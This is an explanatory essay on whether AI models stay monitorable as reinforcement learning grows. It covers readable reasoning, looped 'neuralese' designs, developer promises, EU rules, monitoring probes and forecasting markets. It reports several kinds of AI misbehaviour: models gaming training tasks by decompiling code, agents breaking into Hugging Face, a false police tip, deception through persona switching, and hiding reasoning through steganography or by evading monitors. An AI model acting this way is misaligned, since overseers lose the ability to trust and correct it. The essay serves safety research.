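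One of their in-between cases shows how a system could deceive people without containing a dishonest character. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could portray Alice lying, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, an overseer searching the activations for signs of a lying character would find none, though the system as a whole would still be withholding information.

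Marks and colleagues offer as evidence against the shoggoth view that finished models mostly behave like pretrained ones outside a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a chat, it treated the words as part of a programmer's notebook file and continued the file. It showed no sign of a hidden agenda. This is weak evidence, because an agent with an agenda might have nothing to gain from pursuing it in a notebook file.

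### The case that reinforcement learning ends the benefit

Demski objects to o1 because RL rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, whether or not a person would think that way. This brings back the old problem of specifying exactly what we want. GPT-4's grasp of human concepts was good enough for ordinary use, but Demski doubts that it would remain reliable under a search for the highest score, since researchers can already find odd inputs that make models misapply such concepts.

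*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* distinguishes two uses of RL. RL from human feedback rewards answers that people like, and mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Open-ended RL rewards solving hard problems, which favors planning ahead and means that human ability is no longer a natural limit.

A commenter on one of the posts argued that RL was the safer route to any given level of ability, because a weak text predictor that reasons aloud is easier to watch than a strong one that does the same work internally. The post's author answered that the first question should be whether to reach a dangerous level at all. Two years later, developers have not had to choose between reasoning aloud and stronger internal ability. GPT-6 Astra writes out long reasoning when it needs to, and it can also do far more than its predecessors without writing anything out.

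Another commenter pointed out that developers were rewarding these models for answering questions correctly, not for getting things done in the world. That was a fair reply to a post about o1, but it is much weaker now that developers train agents to carry out long tasks with real tools.

The longest exchange was about how often a model gets feedback. A model has plenty of room for unexpected strategies if it is rewarded only at the end of a long task, and little if feedback is frequent. A commenter under Demski's post predicted that training with rare rewards would be too inefficient to matter until AI had automated safety research, but turned out to mean rewards that come only after a year or more. Today's training falls between frequent feedback and such long delays, with tasks that can take an agent hours.

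Pachocki made a related criticism in September 2026, after running the research behind several of these models. OpenAI aligns models in two broad ways. The first is to reward good conduct during RL, but this can fail in situations that training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers. The second is to rely on what the model learned in pretraining, and Pachocki gives the persona selection model as an example. Further training can weaken what the model learned there. If a model with mostly good thoughts is then trained hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to twist those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks that recent security incidents with another company's model probably involved this kind of motivated reasoning.

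A standard formula shows how quickly it could happen. In many versions of RL, developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting behavior, with a setting β for how heavy the penalty is. The best possible result of such training is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model reasons its way to breaking a rule in one attempt in 1,000, and earns a reward of 1 for breaking it and 0 for keeping it. Training raises that rate to only about 0.3% if the penalty weight β is 1, but to 96% if β is 0.1. The model's reasoning might still express strong concern for the rule, since training has favored chains of thought that find an exception to it. Real training rarely reaches this theoretical optimum, but some developers use a very light penalty or none.

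### How much of training is now reinforcement learning?

Pretraining produced most of the early progress. Toby Ord writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. The emphasis then moved to the training that follows pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone.

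Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show the size of those gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares models' pretraining loss, which is lower for better predictors of text, with their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
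|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best predictor of text in the table, but o1 and o3 both scored higher on the ability index. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests behind the index used different settings for different models, so small gaps in score mean little.

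The leading laboratories don't regularly publish how they divide their computing power between pretraining and post-training, and the available figures cover few models. *DeepSeek V3.2*, a blog post on a Chinese open-weight model, puts the model's post-training at more than 10% of its pretraining compute, while xAI implied that the two were roughly equal for Grok 4. For Cursor's Composer 1.5, from February 2026, post-training took more computing power than the pretraining of its base model, according to Digital Applied, a marketing agency's blog. Composer specializes in programming, where automatic tests make rewards easy to compute, so its ratio may be unusually high. The share of computing power is also a poor measure of how much post-training influences a model, because much of the computation in RL goes into generating attempts and only part of it into changing weights.

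The trend isn't all in one direction either. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss also dropped sharply for an unreleased Anthropic model from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

Preserving models' imitation of people can conflict with preserving their reliance on written reasoning. When models improve through better pretraining, more of their ability comes from human text, but they can also do more without writing out their reasoning. When they improve through RL, they may depend more on written reasoning, but they have more opportunity to move away from human habits. Kaplan raises a version of this problem in response to Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on pretraining loss. If the limits covered only pretraining,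 developers might turn to more RL, which could be riskier.

### How much can a single reward teach?

RL gets very little information from each attempt. A reward that is either pass or fail, with a chance p of passing, carries on average:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information when the model passes half the time and only 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. Each token of human text carries about three bits (log₂ 8) for a model with a perplexity of 8. So 100,000 tokens of human text give the model about 300,000 bits to learn from, while a 100,000-token attempt at a task graded only as pass or fail gives it at most one.

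Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a practical difficulty with training on a final reward. An agent may try to use a tool that doesn't exist, get an error and carry on through hundreds of correct steps, so the final reward hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point where the agent went wrong, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it gives for that step with the hint. This is a return to imitation, but the model now imitates a copy of itself that has seen the hint.

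Comparing bits makes human text look more useful than it is. Most of the 300,000 bits are about names, phrasing and typing errors, while the one bit from the reward is about what the developer wants. Still, the comparison suggests that RL can't easily replace the many facts and concepts that a model learns in pretraining.

I don't think it is as reassuring about character. Picking one character out of a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). If the persona selection model is right, a small amount of training could change which kind of person a model behaves like without changing anything it has learned about people. That would fit the earlier finding that ten harmful examples were enough to get past GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

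### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If RL only brings out what pretraining put there, human text still sets the range of things a model might do. Researchers often test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models given many attempts matched or beat the same models after RL. They concluded that RL mainly makes a model favor reasoning it could already produce. Yuan and colleagues argued that RL can combine existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

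In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used RL on puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made correct moves more likely that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In the larger models, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat, much as Yue and colleagues would expect.

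Both sides are partly right, but whether a strategy was almost absent from the pretrained model or is new may matter less for safety than for theory. If a strategy appears once in a million attempts, no overseer studying the pretrained model would have seen it, and RL can still make it common. In that case, human text would limit which strategies a model could learn, but overseers couldn't use it to predict which ones the model is likely to use.

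These models had at most a billion weights and reasoned in chess moves instead of language. Evidence on large models is mixed. Ord thinks most of RL's gains come from helping models use longer chains of thought well, which would leave the underlying model fairly similar to what it was before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of extra thinking, and that there is little public data on scaling up RL.

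### How far have models drifted?

The clearest measurements compare a model before and after all its post-training. Minder and colleagues found that less than 1% of the internal features they examined were specific to the post-trained version. Many of these relate to refusing requests or to the chat format. By this measure, post-training leaves most of what a model represents unchanged.

Behavior can change more than that figure suggests. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between asking a simple probability question (heads) and asking for a plan to poison a city's water supply (tails). The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the pretrained model gave each side about even odds. Further training had apparently given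 the system a preference, in this case for the harmless task, that affected even its predictions of a coin flip. That is hard to explain if the system only imitates people.

The wording of models' reasoning has drifted too, as the clipped phrasing in the July transcripts showed, but it is still recognizably English. Korbak expects that heavy RL could gradually move reasoning away from readable English, and says that models already use some words in unusual ways, though it's unclear how much this hinders monitoring.

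So far, the misbehavior that models have learned from RL also resembles human misbehavior. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted piece of code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the part it was supposed to write. A resourceful student might cheat in the same way. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both tricks.

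Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that their persona model hadn't seemed to become a worse guide during 2025, even though post-training had grown a great deal. They describe this as an intuition. It predates Astra and comes from people who work closely with one company's models. A better test would repeat measurements at many points in one long RL run, but there are few public results of that kind from the largest models.

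### When does the human text run out?

Pretraining needs text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024 and a version of V4 on 33 trillion, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026). If that growth continued, a single model would need 300 trillion tokens by around 2030.

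The date is less certain than it seems. Developers can delay it by training on good text several times, or bring it closer by throwing out more bad text. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* gives an example in which removing repeated and useless material cut a large web archive from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, about 12% of its original size. Also, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens included records of AI agents at work as well as human writing.

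Text written by models can fill much of the gap, but not by simple copying. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in one document in 1,000. If a model writes 1,000 documents in exactly the right proportions, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the phrase appears in none of them, and a successor trained only on those documents would never see it. Over repeated generations, rare material gradually disappears. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Nature* in 2024. Developers can largely avoid it by keeping human text in the training data and checking what the models write. Checking is easiest in mathematics and programming.

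For safety, the bigger change may be in whom the new model imitates. A model that learns from its predecessors' output also learns habits that RL gave them, including, as described earlier, greater control over the chain of thought. DeepSeek V4's developers went further by training more than ten specialist models and then, in place of a final round of RL, teaching one model to imitate them all. This design still relies heavily on imitation, but much of it is imitation of other models rather than people.

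Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data, because human writing has few characters who are comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory. A developer could in principle write a better role model than the internet provides. But overseers can predict a humanlike model partly because they have a lifetime of experience with people, and they would have no such experience with an invented character.

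Simulated environments also reduce the need for text, because the model produces its own experience by attempting tasks in them. *DeepSeek V3.2* describes a system that generated 1,827 such environments automatically, and Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Many of these still start from programs that people wrote, but the reward depends on whether the tests pass, not on whether the solution is humanlike.

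### Will pretraining on human text survive?

In some fields, AI systems have learned without human examples. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess and Go better than any person purely by playing against itself. Language is much less suited to this. A model with random weights that chose among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from.

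Better pretraining also makes later training work better. Shen and colleagues could predict a chess model's performance after RL from its pretraining loss, and they saw a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports the same relationship for a commercial coding model. In the best splits of computation between pretraining and RL for one small chess model, RL's share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A sensible developer would therefore give RL a larger share as budgets grow, so a rising share doesn't mean that pretraining is being phased out. Cursor, which built Composer 2.5 on another company's pretrained model, is now training a much larger model from scratch.

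The influence of that stage on behavior is less secure. Marks and colleagues expect later training to teach a model more that is new as developers scale it up. They also suggest that humanlike character might stop being the easiest thing for training to build on, for example in a model that reads industrial sensors or runs equipment in hundreds of factories at once. No person has ever done that job, so training has no human example to draw on.

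Overseers could watch for this change by repeating the insecure-code experiment on each new generation of models. Today, a model that learns one bad habit tends to pick up others we would expect in the same sort of person, and asking for the bad behavior in the prompt prevents the spread. If new models stopped showing these results, comparisons with people would no longer be a good guide to their behavior, even if they were first trained on the same human text as earlier models.

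## Can developers and governments keep a feature that costs performance?

Developers could measure how quickly these features are weakening and still abandon them. A company that gives up readable reasoning may get a stronger or cheaper model, while everyone loses some ability to oversee AI. Each company has a reason to switch, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. OpenAI has promised since September 2026 to resist this pressure, but it has not given a figure for how much loss is too much.

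### Two developers and an unreadable design

Suppose two developers, A and B, both sell models that reason in text. Either could switch to a stronger design whose reasoning nobody can read. Switching earns a developer 3 units from better products, but each switch also makes accidents and a public backlash more likely, which costs each developer 2 units, no matter who switched. The rest of society is harmed too, perhaps much more, but neither company's accounts include that harm.

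If A switches alone, A gets 3 − 2 = 1 and B gets −2. If both switch, each gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Each does better by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose customers distrust unreadable models, so a developer that switches to one loses another 2 units in sales. Customers can buy a readable model instead only while the other developer still sells one, so this penalty disappears once both have switched.

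| What happens | A's payoff without the penalty | A's payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither switches | 0 | 0 |
| Only A switches | 1 | −1 |
| Only B switches | −2 | −2 |
| Both switch | −1 | −1 |

With the penalty, A should keep readable reasoning if B keeps it and switch if B switches. Each company's choice now depends on what it believes about the other. If A thinks there is a probability p that B has switched, keeping readable reasoning is worth −2p on average and switching is worth −1. A will switch if p is above one half, so a false rumor that B has switched could start a race that neither company wants. Pachocki was worried about this when he responded within hours to the report on Astra's design.

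A penalty that remained after both developers had switched would be much more effective. Each would then get −3 if both switched, and keeping readable reasoning would be the better choice whatever the other did. Insurers could create such a penalty by refusing to cover models whose reasoning can't be read. Developers would also face one if they couldn't fix or safely use a model without reading its reasoning.

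### Who needs to read the reasoning?

Developers themselves have the strongest need for monitoring. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed more chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's new safeguards. OpenAI now also monitors all outside customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". In November, OpenAI researchers called monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. If a company won't start its next big training run until it can monitor the result, an unreadable design could slow it down, which would shrink the 3 units in the example.

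This need depends on the developer's own standards. A developer that is falling behind can decide that it is confident enough, or that watching a model's actions is sufficient.

Customers have less influence than the example assumes, because they usually can't see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI has hidden it since o1-preview. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. The policy is sensible, but as a result customers can't easily tell when the reasoning becomes less informative. If they notice a switch with probability q, the expected penalty for switching alone is 2q, and A's payoff is 1 − 2q. The threat of lost sales therefore deters A only if customers would notice more than half the time.

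Insurers and courts would also find readable reasoning useful, since it helps to show why an agent caused harm. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not reduce our ability to scrutinize these systems. The incidents it lists include an Anthropic agent's false tip to a real police department. An insurer that couldn't find out why an agent did this might reasonably charge more to cover the agent.

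The benefit of switching may still be fairly small. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says looping is commercially valuable because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. But in the experiments described earlier, looping saved at most about 10% of training compute, and unrestricted latent feedback roughly broke even. This is a good time for an agreement because the companies would give up little. They may switch soon, since Forkast, a trade news site, cites reports from The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring similar designs.

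Even if developers avoided unreadable designs, overseers would still lose some of their ability to read models' reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better pretraining also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. To stop this trend, a developer would have to stop improving its base models, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than giving up loops.

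For the other two features, developers' and overseers' interests still mostly align. Text memory is cheap and carries over when a customer upgrades to a new model, and pretraining on human text makes later training work better. Nobody has to give anything up to keep these features yet, which may be why nearly all the promises so far are about reasoning.

### What have developers promised?

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but spoke only for themselves and could not commit their employers.

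The first industry-wide guidance came in January 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, a body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers:

- develop and publish tests of monitorability
- avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", all else equal
- prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, all else equal, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight
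- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures

The phrase "all else equal" greatly weakens the second and third recommendations. A company facing the dilemma above is considering an unreadable design because it performs better, so all else isn't equal. The fourth recommendation goes a little further, and the Forum gives the example of a developer turning down a slight gain in capability that would make the chain of thought much less legible. But the Forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it specifies no limit, outside checker or penalty.

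When The Information reported seven months later that Astra used recurrent depth, nobody could say whether OpenAI had broken the guidance, because it expressed a preference for one kind of design without settling whether running some layers twice was acceptable. According to Hashim, some people think no company should take even a small step of this kind, to establish a norm that nobody trades monitorability for performance. That rule would be simple to enforce because nobody would have to argue about how much is too much. If the report about Astra is right, OpenAI has already broken that rule, and any new limit will have to be numerical.

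When OpenAI released Astra, it said it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", according to The Stack, a technology news site. It made an exception for "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning evidence that a model's good behavior in training carries over to new situations. OpenAI didn't say what the limit was, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra already is to it. A company that sets its limit after seeing the next model's results will be tempted to make it just loose enough for that model to pass.

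Several researchers asked for a stricter, shared rule at the time. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wanted the leading laboratories to commit never to train a large recurrent model, or any other leading model that nobody could monitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it was well past time to collectively rule out the most dangerous forms of training. Their social media posts did not commit any company to this, but they show that staff at a leading company wanted a binding rule.

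OpenAI has since made broader promises. On September 14, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had begun to write safety cases before any reinforcement learning run that it expected to greatly increase a model's abilities. *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* (李佳, 2026), a Chinese news report, also cites The Information's account of talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about an industry standards body. Altman wanted the companies to go ahead without waiting for legislation, and to explore independent audits.

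A week later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify these practices.

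The most ambitious proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, which argues for limits on how far AI should surpass people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news analysis, explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. The first check would be on monitorability. OpenAI does not say where that threshold would be or how a company would pass. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), a briefing from the same outlet, adds that it is unclear who would verify that a laboratory can spot risky behavior.

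This is much closer to a solution than the earlier promises, because it would apply to competitors too. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, which is consistent with the example. It has held back alone at least once, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and it says the pause hurt it competitively.

OpenAI wants to use perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is linked to how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, so a check based on it should be triggered at about the point when reading that reasoning becomes less useful. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI already has. That would help the companies choose a threshold that the next model hasn't already passed.

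### What does the law require?

The European Union has the clearest reporting duty. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models send safety reports on them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The 2025 position paper asked for monitorability reports, and Constantin writes that the code turns this request into a filing to that office. The code's safety chapter lists a chain of thought that is less legible to people as one example of what a developer should report.

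A duty to report a decline doesn't oblige anyone to prevent it. A company could fully meet that duty by telling the AI Office that its new model's reasoning is much harder to read. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the fines are for breaching duties under the AI Act, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. To fine a developer for losing readable reasoning, the Commission would have to argue that the loss left those risks inadequately controlled.

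The Stack points out that the Act also requires logging in high-risk AI systems, such as those used as safety components, so that people can monitor the risks. Logs help after an accident, but a system can log every action without recording the reasons for it.

| Promise or duty | Limit on lost monitorability | Who checks | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum brief | None | Each developer | Nothing specified |
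| OpenAI's statement with Astra | "A limit", with no figure | OpenAI | OpenAI accepts no further decline without new evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's proposed shared standards | Left open | Left open | Developers show adequate safeguards before going further |
| EU code of practice | None | AI Office | No automatic penalty, though fines are possible under the AI Act |

Britain's AI Security Institute can check some of this from outside. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models and calls monitorability a priority research area. But the institute depends on the time and access developers give it. Astra came out before the institute could finish testing how easily monitors can follow the model's work as an agent.

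### How could outsiders check a limit?

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) has the most detailed plan for outside checks. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and an independent evaluator would verify the figures. To protect trade secrets, a company could report the depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's. The evaluator wouldn't have to see the design. Interviews with employees could be enough, if employees could also report false statements to the evaluator.

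The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood Research argues that a company loses less by abandoning a prototype than a finished model. Covering prototypes would also make a secret switch less attractive, because rivals would learn about it before the product came out. Experts would review the evidence roughly every six months, and perhaps sooner if a new method greatly increased a model's depth. The extra reviews matter because OpenAI released Astra only about two months after Sol.

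Measuring a model's depth won't catch every increase in hidden reasoning, because a model may also learn to use the same layers better. As an additional or alternative check, Redwood Research suggests comparing how much a new method improves a model's overall ability with how much it improves the model's ability without a chain of thought (CoT). If the two had usually risen by the same number of points, but a new method raised overall ability by 2 points and no-CoT ability by 6, reviewers would have good reason to suspect that the method mainly improved the model's hidden reasoning.

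Companies would also test whether a model can hide its reasoning when someone tries to make it. Testers could start with a simple instruction to avoid the monitor, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Training helps testers deal with a model that pretends to be bad at hiding its reasoning.

Under the plan, companies would ideally also disclose whether their agents exchange activations instead of text, and whether they store shared memories as activations. Otherwise, a company could keep its models' reasoning in words but still let its agents coordinate in a way that nobody could read.

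Redwood Research wants each company to publish its own policy on trading performance against monitorability, including what evidence would persuade the company that a suspicious design is safe. It doesn't propose a maximum depth. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's suggests one possible maximum, but OpenAI would first have to let someone verify GPT-4's depth. I think a cap on depth would be the easiest rule to start with, because engineers can calculate depth before they train a model. Models could still learn to reason better within the cap, so it would also need a limit on how well they can reason without a chain of thought.

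Pachocki wants safety standards to become widely mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. Enforcement would lower the payoff from switching. In the example without a customer penalty, switching alone earns 1 unit, so a fine of 4 units deters it if the chance of detection is above 25%. If an auditor caught only one switch in ten, the fine would have to be more than 10 units.

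### Is the chain of thought worth protecting?

Some people at the leading companies think this effort is misdirected. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote during the argument over Astra that reading the chain of thought had always been too brittle a method for long-term safety to depend on. Achiam thought earlier work to protect it had been worthwhile, but opposed making human-readable reasoning a principle. Achiam argued that any strategy based on that principle would eventually fail, and that getting everyone to coordinate around something so brittle would be a serious mistake.

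Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that nobody should break a useful tool early just because it will break eventually, especially without a long-term replacement. Achiam replied that the problem was deeper and called the chain of thought a "fundamentally unsound basis for safety". Shavit disagreed, pointing to a body of research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how well monitoring works and deciding how far to rely on it.

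Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected to the views that interpretability will make readable reasoning unnecessary and that readable reasoning is already useless. Nanda called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and said losing it would be a major tragedy.

Astra's results support both sides. OpenAI's tests detected the decline before the release, as Shavit would hope, but a deceptive model could distort such tests, as an earlier section explained. Achiam is probably right that nobody should build a permanent safety strategy on this feature. Developers still have reason to protect it, because avoiding unreadable designs currently seems to sacrifice little performance, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* suggests that training can restore some lost monitorability.

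Achiam's more serious worry is that people will rely on the chain of thought for too long. A developer could guard against that by keeping reasoning readable but relying on it in a safety case only if recent tests support doing so. Companies may be able to agree on only one or two shared rules, which could protect either readable text or monitorability in general. A rule about monitorability would still apply if techniques changed, but it would be harder to check than a rule about architecture. OpenAI's November proposal covers monitorability in general, which may be partly why it has no threshold yet.

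### Could interpretability take over?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations. If they could do this reliably, developers could give up readable reasoning with much less risk. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum judged that these methods "do not yet meet this bar".

Developers already use the simpler monitoring tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer consists of activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labeled examples. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total is high enough. The later layers are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to what they find.

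Probes need this kind of support because harmful actions are rare. Suppose ten actions in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In every million actions, it would flag nine harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers then have to sort through the flagged actions, which is much easier if they can read why the agent acted.

A probe can also detect only what its designers trained it to detect. Hardly anyone would have built a probe in advance for the July agents' interest in their scorer, but investigators could find that interest by reading what the agents wrote.

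Better monitoring methods may come soon. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to a model's activations as well as its text. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September that monitoring based on interpretability would match or beat chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that interpretability would work that well by then, and noted that the prediction could also come true if the chain of thought lost nearly all its value.

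Researchers also use readable reasoning to check whether new methods give correct results. If a probe indicates that a model is planning to cheat, they can currently read the model's reasoning to see whether it supports that. This check is imperfect, but without it they would have to test new methods mostly on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, and hope that the results carried over to ordinary models.

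## What have forecasters predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

Most of the forecasts about these features that specify a date concern readable reasoning. These forecasters generally gave about even odds that a leading model would reason in activations instead of text by the end of 2027. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, this hasn't happened. But monitors can learn much less from the best models' reasoning than they could a year ago, which hardly anyone predicted.

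### AI 2027 and a reply to it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast, is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 of the scenario, thousands of copies of a model called Agent-2 help OpenBrain make major algorithmic advances. One advance, called neuralese recurrence and memory, adds a "higher-bandwidth thought process" to the model's written reasoning. In the same month, three huge data centers full of Agent-2 copies produce artificial training data, and two more keep updating the model's weights. All three features discussed here would therefore end or weaken at about the same time.

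The scenario came out in April 2025, 23 months before March 2027. Its writers later said that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their medians were somewhat later. This can happen when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. So March 2027 is better read as part of one plausible fast scenario than as a median forecast for neuralese.

Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, replied that language models would still use text-based reasoning at the end of 2027. Lunt expected them to improve little because they were good at recall and step-by-step work but bad at making the unconscious connections that lead to a scientific breakthrough or a good joke. Lunt thought recurrent models might do better but were hard to train and expensive to run. Lunt dismissed the estimates behind *AI 2027* as guesswork but admitted to guessing too.

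### What the markets count as neuralese

Several other forecasts come from *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. Its author, Julian Schulz, set up prediction markets because the proposed safety cases would work only while leading models reasoned in a form people could monitor. He noted that ordinary chatbots had led the field for only two years, from November 2022 to December 2024, before reasoning models took over.

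Some of the markets are about neuralese. Others are about encoded reasoning, in which a model still writes text but readers can't tell what it is thinking. Schulz describes three forms:

- In linguistic drift, the model develops a language of its own.
- In steganography, ordinary-looking text carries a hidden message, for example in the choice between synonyms.
- In alien reasoning, the words are familiar but the concepts are not ones that people use.

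Schulz expected a model that deliberately hid its thoughts to start with linguistic drift rather than steganography, because steganography also requires the text to look innocent. But two things should slow the drift: developers often penalize a model for moving far from its earlier behavior, and its final answers still have to make sense to people.

The markets are on Manifold, where people bet play money and the price serves as an estimate of probability. Whether GPT-6 Astra counts depends on each market's wording. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* covers state-of-the-art (SOTA) models, roughly the best three to five in use, and requires that activations can pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token. If the reports about Astra's design are right, it uses only a small, fixed number of loops, so it probably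 doesn't count.

There is a case for the other answer, because the market's examples of neuralese include a connection that feeds activations back into earlier layers, as a loop does. Some looped designs also let developers choose the number of rounds after training, which is one possible meaning of "arbitrary". OpenAI has not published enough about Astra to show which answer is correct. Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* has the same definition but requires every leading model to meet it, so Astra alone couldn't resolve it.

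A Manifold market by a different creator sets a much lower bar. It asks when the best language model will reason in latent space, meaning in its activations. The model only has to produce a vector and process it at least once more with the same weights before writing anything. When a trader asked about the recurrent-depth design behind Huginn, the creator took a quick look and thought it would count. By that standard one extra loop is enough, so Astra would count if the creator also judged it the best model on hard reasoning tests. A trader could object that the rules exclude work within a single forward pass, and that a few loops before one token are still a single pass.

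Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* (2025) is based on a prediction that Scott Alexander drew from *AI 2027*. The question's creator plans to resolve it mainly by whether people can follow the model's thinking. An ordinary transformer whose reasoning had turned into gibberish would count, while a looped model that wrote clear and complete reasoning might not. Astra probably doesn't count, because people can still generally understand its reasoning.

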